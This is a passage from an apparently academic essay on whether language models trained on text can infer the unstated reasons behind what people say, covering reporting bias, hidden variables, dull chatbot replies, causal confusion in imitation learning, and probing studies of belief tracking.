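Colour is a good test because people have little reason to mention an object's usual colour. In Google's collection of digitized books, for example, "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana". The language model RoBERTa gave green as the colour of most bananas. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models the same kind of question. For 198 objects with one typical colour, the colour that books mention most often was right 44 per cent of the time. Three versions of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, scored 53, 73 and 81 per cent after seeing five worked examples. The larger models' answers were also closer to human judgments and further from the word counts, as one would expect if they were learning about the world and not just about word frequencies.

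This is strong evidence against a fixed upper limit, at least for colour, but it doesn't show how the models did it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have remembered longer passages that do describe an object's usual colour, or may have learned to treat a word like "most" as a cue for the typical case.

Results are less encouraging for models that learn from images and their captions. Someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it or say who is standing to the left of whom. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of two billion web captions describe where things are in relation to each other, and the same share mention that something is absent. They then tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, trained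 on different amounts of data. More computation did not improve performance on questions about position or about before and after, and helped very little with negation. It helped with counting, which captions mention more often, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy at any realistic size.

Asking people for the missing information worked better. People mentioned what was absent from a picture in 2 out of 100 captions without being asked, and in 52 when the instructions asked for it. Kamath and colleagues also trained an existing model further on data containing about as much counting as their instructions produce. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain was modest and the experiment small, but the result suggests that the problem was the data rather than the kind of model. Captions written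 by GPT-4 had much the same gaps as human ones, so machine-written training data doesn't fill them automatically.

Size may have helped with bananas and not with "left of" because a model can carry a colour over from one object to another more easily than it can a relation. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks about the same on a shoe and on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". The training data also differed. CLIP learned only from captions, while a text model like PaLM was also trained on books and encyclopedias, whose writers had other reasons to mention colours. The commercial systems in the same study, all from 2024 or earlier, did far better than CLIP on position, and the best scored 98 per cent or more. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from size and how much from descriptions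 by people who had been asked to say where things were.

Reporting bias ought to damage a model's knowledge of what is typical, which Chi and colleagues have measured most recently. Before their dialogue experiment, they asked people and language models how likely various everyday events are, for example that someone thanking their boss is sincere, or is in tears. They tried 28 combinations of model and questioning method, and scored agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, separately for events meant to be typical and events meant to be unusual. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4, when allowed to reason before answering, got above 0.4 on both, scoring 0.43 and 0.51. It was also the only one to repeat its rating more than 80 per cent of the time for both kinds of event when the question came up again in a dialogue.

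These scores are low for such simple questions, but there are reasons not to read too much into them. This type of agreement score tends to be low when one answer dominates, as "likely" presumably does for events chosen to be typical. People often disagreed with the intended labels too, rating the typical event likely and the unusual one unlikely in only 36 per cent of the newly written sets. GPT-5.4 was the only proprietary model in the study and is no longer OpenAI's newest. The results still fit the earlier pattern in which more capable models are better at judging what is ordinary, and they show no sign of a limit to this improvement. They don't show that reporting bias caused the remaining errors.

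### What other kinds of text supply

Some facts that adults leave out of conversation with each other appear in other writing and speech. Study guides tell students to start revising weeks before an exam. Novels describe a character spending the evening at her desk while her friends are out, and parents explain to small children that the stove is hot and that the shop shuts at night. Grice's maxim predicts this as well, because a fact that would be superfluous between two adults is informative to a child or a beginner.

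Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions through which even texts for adults reveal what the writer considers normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" shows that people generally sleep every day. The models of 2020 made poor use of such hints. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences of the "but it didn't" type to help models choose the more likely outcome of an event, accuracy usually fell, apparently because the models gave too little weight to the "not". The larger models' success with colours suggests that the problem was a weakness of those particular models rather than a lack of evidence in the text.

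Other writing can supply much of the common sense that a conversation leaves unsaid, though not the facts and motives peculiar to that conversation. This helps a model pretrained on books, manuals and most of the public web, but not much a chatbot trained only on helpdesk sessions or film subtitles, which is the kind Li had in mind. Even the larger model will miss some things, because every kind of writing leaves out what its readers are expected to know. A recipe that calls for two eggs doesn't say to leave out the shells. Gordon and Van Durme also suspect that some knowledge is never stated anywhere, such as that an object can't be in two places at once or that nobody can grab what is out of reach. Their paper has to state both facts to give them as examples, but a better defence of text is that people constantly write sentences that depend on such facts, for instance when a character fetches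 a ladder to get something down from a shelf.

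## Hidden reasons and what a transcript can settle

A model can't tell whether the student who turned down the party really has an exam, even if it has read every study guide. Her reason for that reply is what statisticians call a hidden variable, a quantity that influences the data without appearing in it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) treat a speaker's intentions, emotional state and private information as a hidden variable for a language model.

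Write z for the reason, and keep H for the dialogue so far and R for the reply. The rules of probability give

P(R | H) = Σ_z P(R | H, z) P(z | H)

where Σ_z means that one adds up over all the possible reasons. P(z | H) is how common a reason is among people in that situation, and P(R | H, z) is how likely someone with that reason is to give this reply. Training on transcripts brings the model's probabilities close to the left side. Nobody works out the right side directly because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, nobody knows what form the hidden information takes. Training therefore constrains the total but not the terms that make it up, much as a restaurant bill for 60 pounds doesn't show who ordered what.

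### Two colleges with identical transcripts

Suppose that at one college, half the students invited to a party have an exam the next day. They answer "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow", and the rest answer "See you there". At a second college, nobody has an exam, but half the invited students dislike the host and give the same excuse in the same words. The rest go to the party.

At both colleges, the probability of the exam reply is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The students who give this reply have exams at one college and dislike the host at the other, but the pairs of invitation and reply are identical. More pairs or a better learner would not help distinguish the two colleges, because their data do not differ.

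Suppose the conversations continue, and the person who sent the invitation replies, "I heard they've moved the exam to next week." Suppose also that 90 per cent of the students with a real exam then agree to come, while only 20 per cent of the excuse-makers agree and the other 80 per cent give a new excuse. The longer transcripts from the two colleges now look quite different. For a reader who knows these figures, a student's second answer is good evidence of whether the exam was real. If the student is equally likely to be from either college, one who agrees to come has an 82 per cent chance of having told the truth about the exam (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)), and one who gives another reason not to come has an 11 per cent chance.

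Some uncertainty remains, because the excuse-makers who gave in look just like the students whose exam really moved, and some of the second excuses are true. If every excuse-maker gave in as readily as the honest students did, the longer transcripts would be identical again. The conversations show that some students stay away even when the obstacle disappears, but a learner needs other evidence to connect this with disliking the host, such as a message in which one of them complains about him to a friend.

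The example refutes the idea that enough invitation-and-reply pairs will always reveal people's reasons. It doesn't show that transcripts in general can't reveal them. The reasons stayed ambiguous, however many pairs there were, only because the two colleges matched perfectly. When real people have different reasons, the difference tends to show in something else they say.

### Why the likeliest reply is often dull

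Hidden reasons also help explain why early neural chatbots so often answered "I don't know". Suppose someone asks "What are you doing tonight?" and the other person is equally likely to be revising, working late, visiting a sister or seeing a film. Whichever it is, the person names it with a probability of 0.6, says "I don't know" with a probability of 0.2, and otherwise says one of many rarer things. A model given only the question should assign "I'm revising" a probability of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the same for each of the other three plans. "I don't know" can come from all four cases, so its probability is 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20. A program that picks the most likely reply will therefore say "I don't know", even though in each case the person is three times as likely to name the actual plan.

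The model's probabilities are correct here, since a model that had learned all four plans, how common they are and what people say in each case would arrive at the same 0.15 and 0.20. The dull reply comes from the rule for choosing a reply. If the program instead drew replies at random in proportion to their probability, it would name one of the four plans 60 per cent of the time. Dull replies are therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned why people say things.

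Li's measurements in *Teaching Machines to Converse* fit this pattern. A model he trained on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles ranked "I don't know" as the best answer to "what is your name?", with an average probability of about 0.40 per word, compared with about 0.21 for "My name is Robert". Li observes that dull replies are much alike, whereas interesting ones vary and so share the remaining probability.

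His remedy was to choose the reply that has the most to do with the message, by a measure called mutual information:

score(R) = log P(R | H) − λ log P(R)

P(R) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalize replies that are common everywhere. By Bayes' theorem, ranking replies by this score is the same as ranking them by

(1 − λ) log P(R | H) + λ log P(H | R)

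which favours replies from which someone could guess the message. Hardly anyone could guess the question from "I don't know". If "I don't know" makes up 2 per cent of all replies and "I'm revising" 0.1 per cent, "I'm revising" wins in the example above for any λ greater than about 0.1.

Li trained his models in the ordinary way and used the new score only when choosing what to say. Subtracting log P(R) penalizes a reply for being fluent as well as for being common, and the program began to select ungrammatical sentences, so Li applied the penalty only to the first few words. The second version of the score uses P(H | R), which can't be calculated until the reply is complete. The program therefore produced a long list of candidates first, then reordered it using a second model that Li had trained to predict messages from replies. The table compares this second version with an ordinary model.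 BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with replies that people wrote, on a scale of 0 to 100. Variety is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words.

| Training data | BLEU, ordinary choice | BLEU, mutual information | Variety, ordinary choice | Variety, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 4.31 | 5.22 | 0.107 | 0.270 |
| Film subtitles | 7.16 | 8.26 | 0.133 | 0.288 |

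Variety more than doubled in both cases. The gain in quality is less certain. Human judges preferred the new replies on 1,000 Twitter messages, but only by a small margin, and Li had told them to prefer more specific replies, which the method promotes. The new score gave the model no information about itself. Its top answers to "what is your name?" became "Blue!", "Peter" and "Tyler".

Chatbots have given worse replies when they searched more thoroughly for the likeliest one, which is further evidence that the fault lies in how they choose their output. The likeliest reply is probably the wrong thing to search for. On the Twitter data, greedy search, which often misses the likeliest reply, produced more varied replies than a wide beam search and scored slightly higher on BLEU. In *Translation vs. Dialogue*, Hu, Le and colleagues (2020) kept only three unfinished replies at a time for their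 chatbot, compared with ten for their translation system, because a wider search tended to end in "I don't know".

Researchers have proposed several other explanations for dull replies. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that they arise whenever an input has many equally good outputs. They tested this on translation, where the same kind of network normally does well, by pairing English sentences in the training data with random German ones. With the correct pairs, the network's translations were 99 per cent as long as the human ones. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, they were 93 per cent as long, and with all of them shuffled, 74 per cent. The translations made after shuffling also used more common words. The study's ordinary chatbot gave replies 81 per cent as long as people's.

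Shuffling imitates conversation only crudely, because a random German sentence isn't a plausible translation of the sentence it's paired with. But human replies do vary a lot. When Hu and colleagues had four doctoral students answer the same 300 messages and compared each student's replies with the others', the BLEU score was 8.6, against 42.6 for a similar comparison of human translations. Hidden reasons account for some of this variety, and chance and differences in wording account for the rest, so the explanation based on variety generalizes the one based on hidden reasons more than it competes with it.

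*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) blames dull replies on over-confidence, and this is a serious competing explanation. It reports that the probability a network gave its most likely next word kept rising as the network wrote a reply. However, the paper's evidence was one message, and it had not yet tested a remedy. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019) traces the over-confidence to training that favours frequent words, and reports more varied replies after correcting for this. If that is right, some of the learned probabilities are wrong, and a better rule for choosing replies can only partly make up for the error. Even then, the error would concern how often people use certain words, not why they use them.

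### Learning the wrong cue

A learner can also miss a reason that is in plain view. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and dashboard and a record of the human driver's actions. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking very well from the light and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When the network drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake for the pedestrian. A network that learns from the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian, and drives well.

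De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. They produced it in several simple games by adding the player's previous action to the learner's input. In Pong, the extra information made the learner better at predicting recorded moves it hadn't trained on, but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier study of driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given its car's recent positions predicted human driving better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

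These results assume that the learner can see the true cause but has not been told which of its inputs that is, and that conditions change when the learner takes over. If a network only had to predict a human driver's next action, the brake light would remain a good cue.

A chatbot meets the same conditions, because its own messages become part of the dialogue it responds to. A helpdesk worker who has apologized once often apologizes again because the customer is still angry. A model could learn instead that apologies follow apologies, and keep apologizing to a customer who has cheered up. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. We can't learn from experiments on games and driving how often large language models do this in conversation.

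As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then found out which subset worked. They either let the network act and recorded its rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. Neither method is possible with only a finished transcript. Training on human preferences adds new information, but the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems that learned what to reward from people's comparisons still picked up the wrong cues, even with many comparisons.

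### Copying someone who knows more

Covering the dashboard doesn't help if the learner never sees the real cause. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a system that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the speed and position of the cars but not their tail lights, which the human drivers use to decide when to slow down. In the simplest version, the tail light of the car in front is on half the time, whatever else the drone records, and the right action depends on that light. The human driver always acts correctly and scores 1, while a system that copies the recorded behaviour perfectly brakes at random and scores 0.5, however much footage it has.

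Zhang and colleagues also prove exactly when copying can guarantee results as good as the demonstrator's. They assume that the diagram of what influences what is known, but that success is not recorded. Copying is safe if the learner can see a set of facts that, once accounted for, leave the action's own effect as the only connection between the action and success. The tail light breaks this condition because it affects both when the driver brakes and whether braking is right. If it affected only the driver's behaviour, copying would be safe. When no such set exists, no copier can match the demonstrator in every situation that fits the diagram, although the particular numbers in the data may still make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to series of actions, which are closer to a conversation.

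By this standard, only some hidden reasons matter in conversation. A helpdesk worker may have a screen that shows whether a server is down. The state of the server affects both what he tells the customer and whether his advice works, so a system that copies his words without seeing the screen will give worse advice. The student's dislike of the host doesn't matter if the system only has to play a convincing student in a game. It can give the exam excuse about as often as real students do, because nobody's success depends on the true reason.

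The formula at the start of the section shows that drawing a reply from P(R | H) is mathematically the same as drawing a reason z at random from P(z | H) and then replying as someone with that reason would. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a system copying the helpdesk worker therefore in effect guesses the missing fact and replies as confidently as a person who had checked it. The system should ask the customer or say that it can't see the server, but it seldom asks, because the worker it copies could see the server and seldom needed to. The post applies the same argument to common sense. People don't ask about what is obvious to them, so a model with less information than they have learns to ask too few questions.

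Ortega and colleagues show how such a guess can reinforce itself. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it opens a box at random. It then predicts that it will certainly find the prize, because the expert always did, when the actual chance is 50 per cent.

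When the model watches the expert open box a, it should update its beliefs about the hidden location z:

P(z | a) ∝ P(a | z) P(z)

When it has chosen the box itself, it should not:

P(z | do(a)) = P(z)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model took without knowing z, so the action carries no information about z. Training a model only to continue transcripts does not teach it to distinguish its own actions from the expert's, because every action in the transcripts was the expert's.

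Ortega and colleagues simulated a learner that faced five slot machines and copied an expert who chose the best one 60 per cent of the time. They ran the simulation three times, for twenty rounds each. When the learner treated its own choices as the expert's, it stuck mainly to the wrong machine in two of the three runs, despite poor rewards. It ended up choosing mainly the best machine in all three runs when it treated those choices as its own.

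In a language model, the actions are words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as though Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author usually know who it is. This is the closest any of these results comes to Li's argument, and Ortega and colleagues even summarize their result as "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions."

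That summary overstates their analysis, in which the error is small when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden information and disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, work out when a longer history is enough. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout, that feedback carries some information about it, and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. Under those conditions, a learner that trains on the consequences of its own actions eventually does about as well as the expert, but one that only copies records may not. In a test with five options, the copying learner sometimes chose one at random and repeated it for 2,000 rounds, and so was right only a fifth of the time. Small changes in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could determine whether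 it succeeded.

Many conversations meet these conditions. In a support chat about a server outage, the server usually stays down for the length of the chat, the customer reports whether the advice worked, and a wrong suggestion can be followed by a better one. Other conversations don't meet them; for example, an insult in the second message may end the conversation.

Douglas and colleagues also found that retraining the model on its own actions and their results helps, because the new records include guesses that failed. More records of the original kind don't help, since the model already predicts them correctly. They proved that repeated retraining removes the error in the limit and confirmed the improvement in small games. They argue that the later stages of an assistant's training, in which it learns from its own outputs, probably work partly in this way. That is plausible, but they did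 not test it on language models.

Robotics research has continued to make progress on hidden causes. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish facts that the demonstrator sees but the learner doesn't from disturbances that neither sees. Their method uses the earlier history to handle both, and it outperforms previous methods on simulated control tasks. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a learner can use this history to infer part of what the demonstrator saw.

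In Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated robots cross large mazes while a hidden wind disturbs their compasses. Methods that ignored causes learned to rely on the compass and almost never reached the goal. The two new methods disregard the compass and, on average, succeeded 90 per cent as often as the demonstrator. But Tagor and colleagues had to supply a diagram of what causes what, which they could do because they had designed the mazes. Nobody has such a diagram for conversation, so this success doesn't transfer directly. It does show that a learner can imitate someone with more information quite well if it ignores misleading cues and its observations give it enough information about what is hidden.

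### What behaviour leaves open about aims

Even a learner that can predict everything a person will do cannot tell from that behaviour alone what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of a set of aims and a planner, which turns the aims into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Since the observer knows neither, any aims are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a student who stays in to revise may want to pass and be good at planning, but the same behaviour would fit a student who wants to fail and is bad at planning.

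Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second explanation, which most people would dismiss as needlessly complicated, is about as simple as the first. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Changing a student who wants to pass and plans well into one who wants to fail and plans backwards hardly lengthens the program, because it adds only two minus signs, which cancel out and leave her actions the same. Other absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. The student may have no aims and merely follow a fixed list of responses, or her only aim may be to do exactly what she does at each moment.

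A realistic explanation is probably longer than these because it has to include the details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. The whole result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language and assumes that the observer starts with no view about how rational people are. Even a modest assumption, such as that people usually do what gets them what they want, rules out the student who plans backwards.

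The result applies to conversation with little change, because speech is behaviour too. If the student says "I really want to pass", an observer with no assumptions just has one more action to explain. The same is true of human observers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's aims and often agree, even though the evidence alone isn't enough to do so. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that these assumptions don't come from observation.

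Human text at least gives a model examples of those assumptions at work. Novels, gossip and court judgments are full of people explaining why somebody did something, and a model that predicts such explanations well has to produce ones that people find reasonable. No amount of text can prove that the explanations are correct, but people have no such proof either. The person who invited the student can ask her flatmate or look for her in the library, which a model with only the transcript can't do, but he replies "good luck" without checking whether there is an exam.

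## Prediction as a way of inferring reasons

During training, a program that has only the transcript has to predict what the student writes next. If she really has an exam, she may complain about revising or ask to borrow someone's notes. If she made it up, she is more likely to change the subject. Her beliefs and aims cause her words, so a program that could work them out would predict her words better. Several researchers have concluded that a system which predicts words well enough must in effect infer the reasons behind them. That would refute premise 4, that a learner which only matches transcripts does not acquire what the transcripts leave out.

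### Sutskever, Yudkowsky and Andreas

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2014 translation paper and was by then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the boldest version of this argument in a 2023 interview. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict what people write might match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said that people behave as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a system could deduce all of these from next-token prediction, because compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what produces them. This can be true only of very good compression, since an ordinary zip program compresses text by finding repeated strings. Sutskever did not say how good a predictor would have to be.

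Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone writes can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can easily make up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but a predictor that had heard the first three and gave "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent would have to know the speaker extremely well. In another example, a web page lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The person who wrote the page only had to multiply, while the predictor has to find the factors. Yudkowsky writes that GPT-4's task in training is "to model what you were thinking", but adds that he isn't saying GPTs have reached the level of his imaginary predictor.

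In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who think a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. Some commenters correctly objected that a description of the perfect predictor tells us very little about what a real network will learn. Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds, because the training objective keeps rewarding better inferences about the writer however good the model already is. His contrast between predicting and imitating is partly a matter of wording, since pretraining a GPT is imitation learning in the sense defined earlier, but the post shows that this kind of imitation is harder than the name suggests.

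In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models, while predicting the next word, *sometimes* infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people mentioned in the text. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say. These claims are modest enough to test. In his account, a writer has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and then writes. The training data contain only the writing, but a model that has to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" will do better if it can infer what else a person with this rare belief is likely to think.

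Andreas demonstrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article had one author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 short articles and trained a small LSTM on them without labelling the articles by author. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for one type of author, that type believed 89 per cent of the statements it produced. The network's output didn't reflect a single consistent set of beliefs, because it wrote as a different author from one article to the next.

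The inference was easy with the encyclopedia because there were only three types of author and little else to learn. For real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

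### Updating on each message

Suppose a woman is messaging a friend about a short story she has written. She may want criticism, or she may just want the friend to be pleased for her, and at the start the two are equally likely. The chance that she will ask in her third message whether the ending works is 60 per cent if she wants criticism and 4 per cent if she doesn't.

Her first message is "I've finally finished my story!" People who want criticism start this way 10 per cent of the time, and people who want to share their pleasure do so 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she wants criticism falls to

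(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25

Her second message is "The competition closes on Friday", which has a probability of 30 per cent if she wants criticism and 5 per cent if she doesn't. The same calculation raises the probability that she wants criticism from 0.25 to 0.67. At each stage, the chance that she will ask about the ending is the average of 60 and 4 per cent, weighted by the probabilities of the two reasons.

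| Messages so far | Chance that she wants criticism | Chance that her third message asks about the ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32% |
| "I've finally finished my story!" | 25% | 18% |
| "The competition closes on Friday." | 67% | 41% |

A system that ignored the messages and always predicted 32 per cent would be right on average over all such conversations, but it would have a higher loss than one that made the update. Training therefore rewards the system for doing something equivalent to inferring her reason, without being told that she has one. But the reward is small. After the second message, predicting 41 per cent instead of 32 lowers the expected loss by about 0.02, whereas the average loss per word of Vinyals and Le's helpdesk model was about 2. A network with limited capacity can usually reduce its loss more by improving its grammar.

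The system also needs only the last column of the table. A perfect predictor has to distinguish only between conversations that are likely to continue differently. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that in games such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards, a model must carry at least as much information as P(z | H), the probabilities of the hidden facts given what has happened so far. This is true only when a change in those probabilities would change the prediction. At the two colleges with identical transcripts, a model would get no reward for distinguishing exams from excuses.

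### Learning from what people don't bother to say

The theorem in Merrill and colleagues makes the argument precise for one kind of inference, from a sentence to what it entails. The evidence for an entailment comes from what speakers leave out. Someone who has said "John has two cats" has little reason to add "John has a cat", because the listener already knows that.

The theorem describes speakers by a formula. A speaker with beliefs w who has just said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

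exp(α × I(y | x, w) − c(y))

Here I is the information that y gives the listener beyond what x already gave, c is the effort of saying y (its length, for example), and α is how much the speaker cares about informing the listener compared with saving effort. If the speaker believes y is false, I is minus infinity, so the speaker never says it. If y is redundant, I is zero and only the effort matters. If y is news, I is positive and raises the probability. Redundant sentences should therefore be rarer than news that takes the same effort to say, but not as rare as statements the speaker believes are false.

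The test estimates how rare a redundant sentence should be from how often people say it twice in a row, since the repetition is always redundant. Suppose that someone who has just said "John has a cat" is ten times as likely to stop as to repeat it. Someone who has just said "John has two cats" should then also be ten times as likely to stop as to add "John has a cat". After "John has a dog", the ratio will normally be different, because some speakers would be adding new information and others believe John has no cat. The equation given earlier compares the ratio after "John has a cat" with the ratio after the other sentence.

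The proof assumes that speakers say only what they believe, that they all balance information against effort in the same way, and that listeners take in everything the first time. It also assumes that the learner has the exact probability of every text. Even under these assumptions, a match between the two ratios does not quite prove entailment, because the ratios can also match when the sentences nearly contradict each other. The researchers reported this exception in a later correction.

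Merrill and colleagues prove another result that requires much weaker assumptions. If any two candidate meanings would give some text different probabilities, a perfect model's probabilities determine which meaning is right. However, the proof doesn't show how to find that meaning, and it doesn't apply when two possibilities would lead people to write exactly the same things.

The test separated entailing pairs from others better than chance in a simulation with a language of seven sentences and speakers who obeyed the formula. It worked better with a simple language model than with raw counts. The researchers expected more trouble with real text because the equation depends on the probability of saying the same thing twice. People seldom repeat themselves, so a network can estimate this probability badly and still have a low loss.

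*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* found that, on natural text, the test works better in reverse, because a sentence is more likely to come next, not less, when the previous one entails it. Across six families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, the reversed test beat chance on four general collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing or not. The pattern broadly held after the researchers removed contradictory pairs. Models that predicted text better also tended to score higher on the reversed test, as one would expect if learning to predict involves learning about meaning. But the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or".

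The researchers also checked how often people write something that the previous five sentences already entail. They found it in at least 0.24 per cent of cases on Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. By their estimate, the theory allows for only a few in 100,000. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions, and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but correcting the test for this did not restore the predicted direction. A better explanation may be that giving the details first makes a conclusion easier to take in. This explanation is still rough, and it doesn't account for "and" and "or".

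The reversal undermines the theory that speakers avoid redundancy more than it undermines the case for learning from prediction. A language model doesn't have to assume that theory, because it can learn from the text how redundant people are. But the result also shows that information in a model's probabilities can be hard to interpret, since the researchers needed pairs labelled by people to discover that they had the direction wrong.

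### Looking inside the models

Researchers can't determine from a model's predictions alone how it makes them, so they also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They usually fit a probe, a simple classifier or formula that reads some fact from the activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) builds on a result by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained small transformers on strings of symbols from a process with hidden states. The activations contained the probabilities of those states, updated after every symbol. However, the strings were artificial and contained nothing else that would take up the networks' capacity.

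Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, repeated the test with text closer to English. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each new token, the direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text of 400,000 of these documents, without any information about the directions.

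For comparison, Jerpelea calculated what an ideal observer would believe at each token if it knew the rule for changing direction and exactly how each direction affected the writer's choice of words. This observer identified the current direction 76 per cent of the time. A probe of the new model's activations identified it 58 per cent of the time, where chance was 12.5 per cent. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 52 per cent on the same documents. The two models did equally well up to the first change of direction, before which knowing the ring doesn't help. The first model had therefore learned both which words go with the hidden variable and how that variable changes. This is good evidence that training on next-word prediction can teach a network to track a hidden cause, but the cause here was an arbitrary push unrelated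 to anyone's reasons.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a speaker's intention could be identified from a model's activations. In each test message, someone shares a thing they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of a message end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in the sentence before, which Kwon worded in eight ways for each intention. A probe read the activations at the point where the model was about to reply. Kwon trained it on seven wordings and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by recognizing particular words. The probe identified the intention correctly every time in all six models tested, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while a classifier that used only word counts was right 48 per cent of the time.

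The probe was also right 99 per cent of the time on versions of two of the models that had only been pretrained, before any training as assistants, which bears directly on premise 4. But a sender who writes "I'd rather hear the flaws now" has stated the reason, so Kwon ran a second test in which the sender only implied it, for example by saying that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going in their portfolio. Accuracy was between 87 and 95 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for word counts. This is much closer to inferring something unsaid, though Kwon reports it only for models that had already had training beyond pretraining.

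### Changing the activations to change the answer

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as they expect. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, with 80 simple stories about which Llama-3-70B had answered questions correctly. In each story, two people in a restaurant fill two containers with different drinks, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what one of them believes a container holds.

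The researchers ran the model on one story and copied some of its activations into a run on another. Suppose the right answer to the first story is "tea" and the right answer to the second is "coffee". When they copied activations from the later layers, the model answered "tea" to the second story in all 80 cases. When they copied from certain middle layers, it consistently answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink mentioned in the second story, as tea was in the first. Apparently, the middle layers held a reference to the position of the right drink, and later layers used that reference to look up the word.

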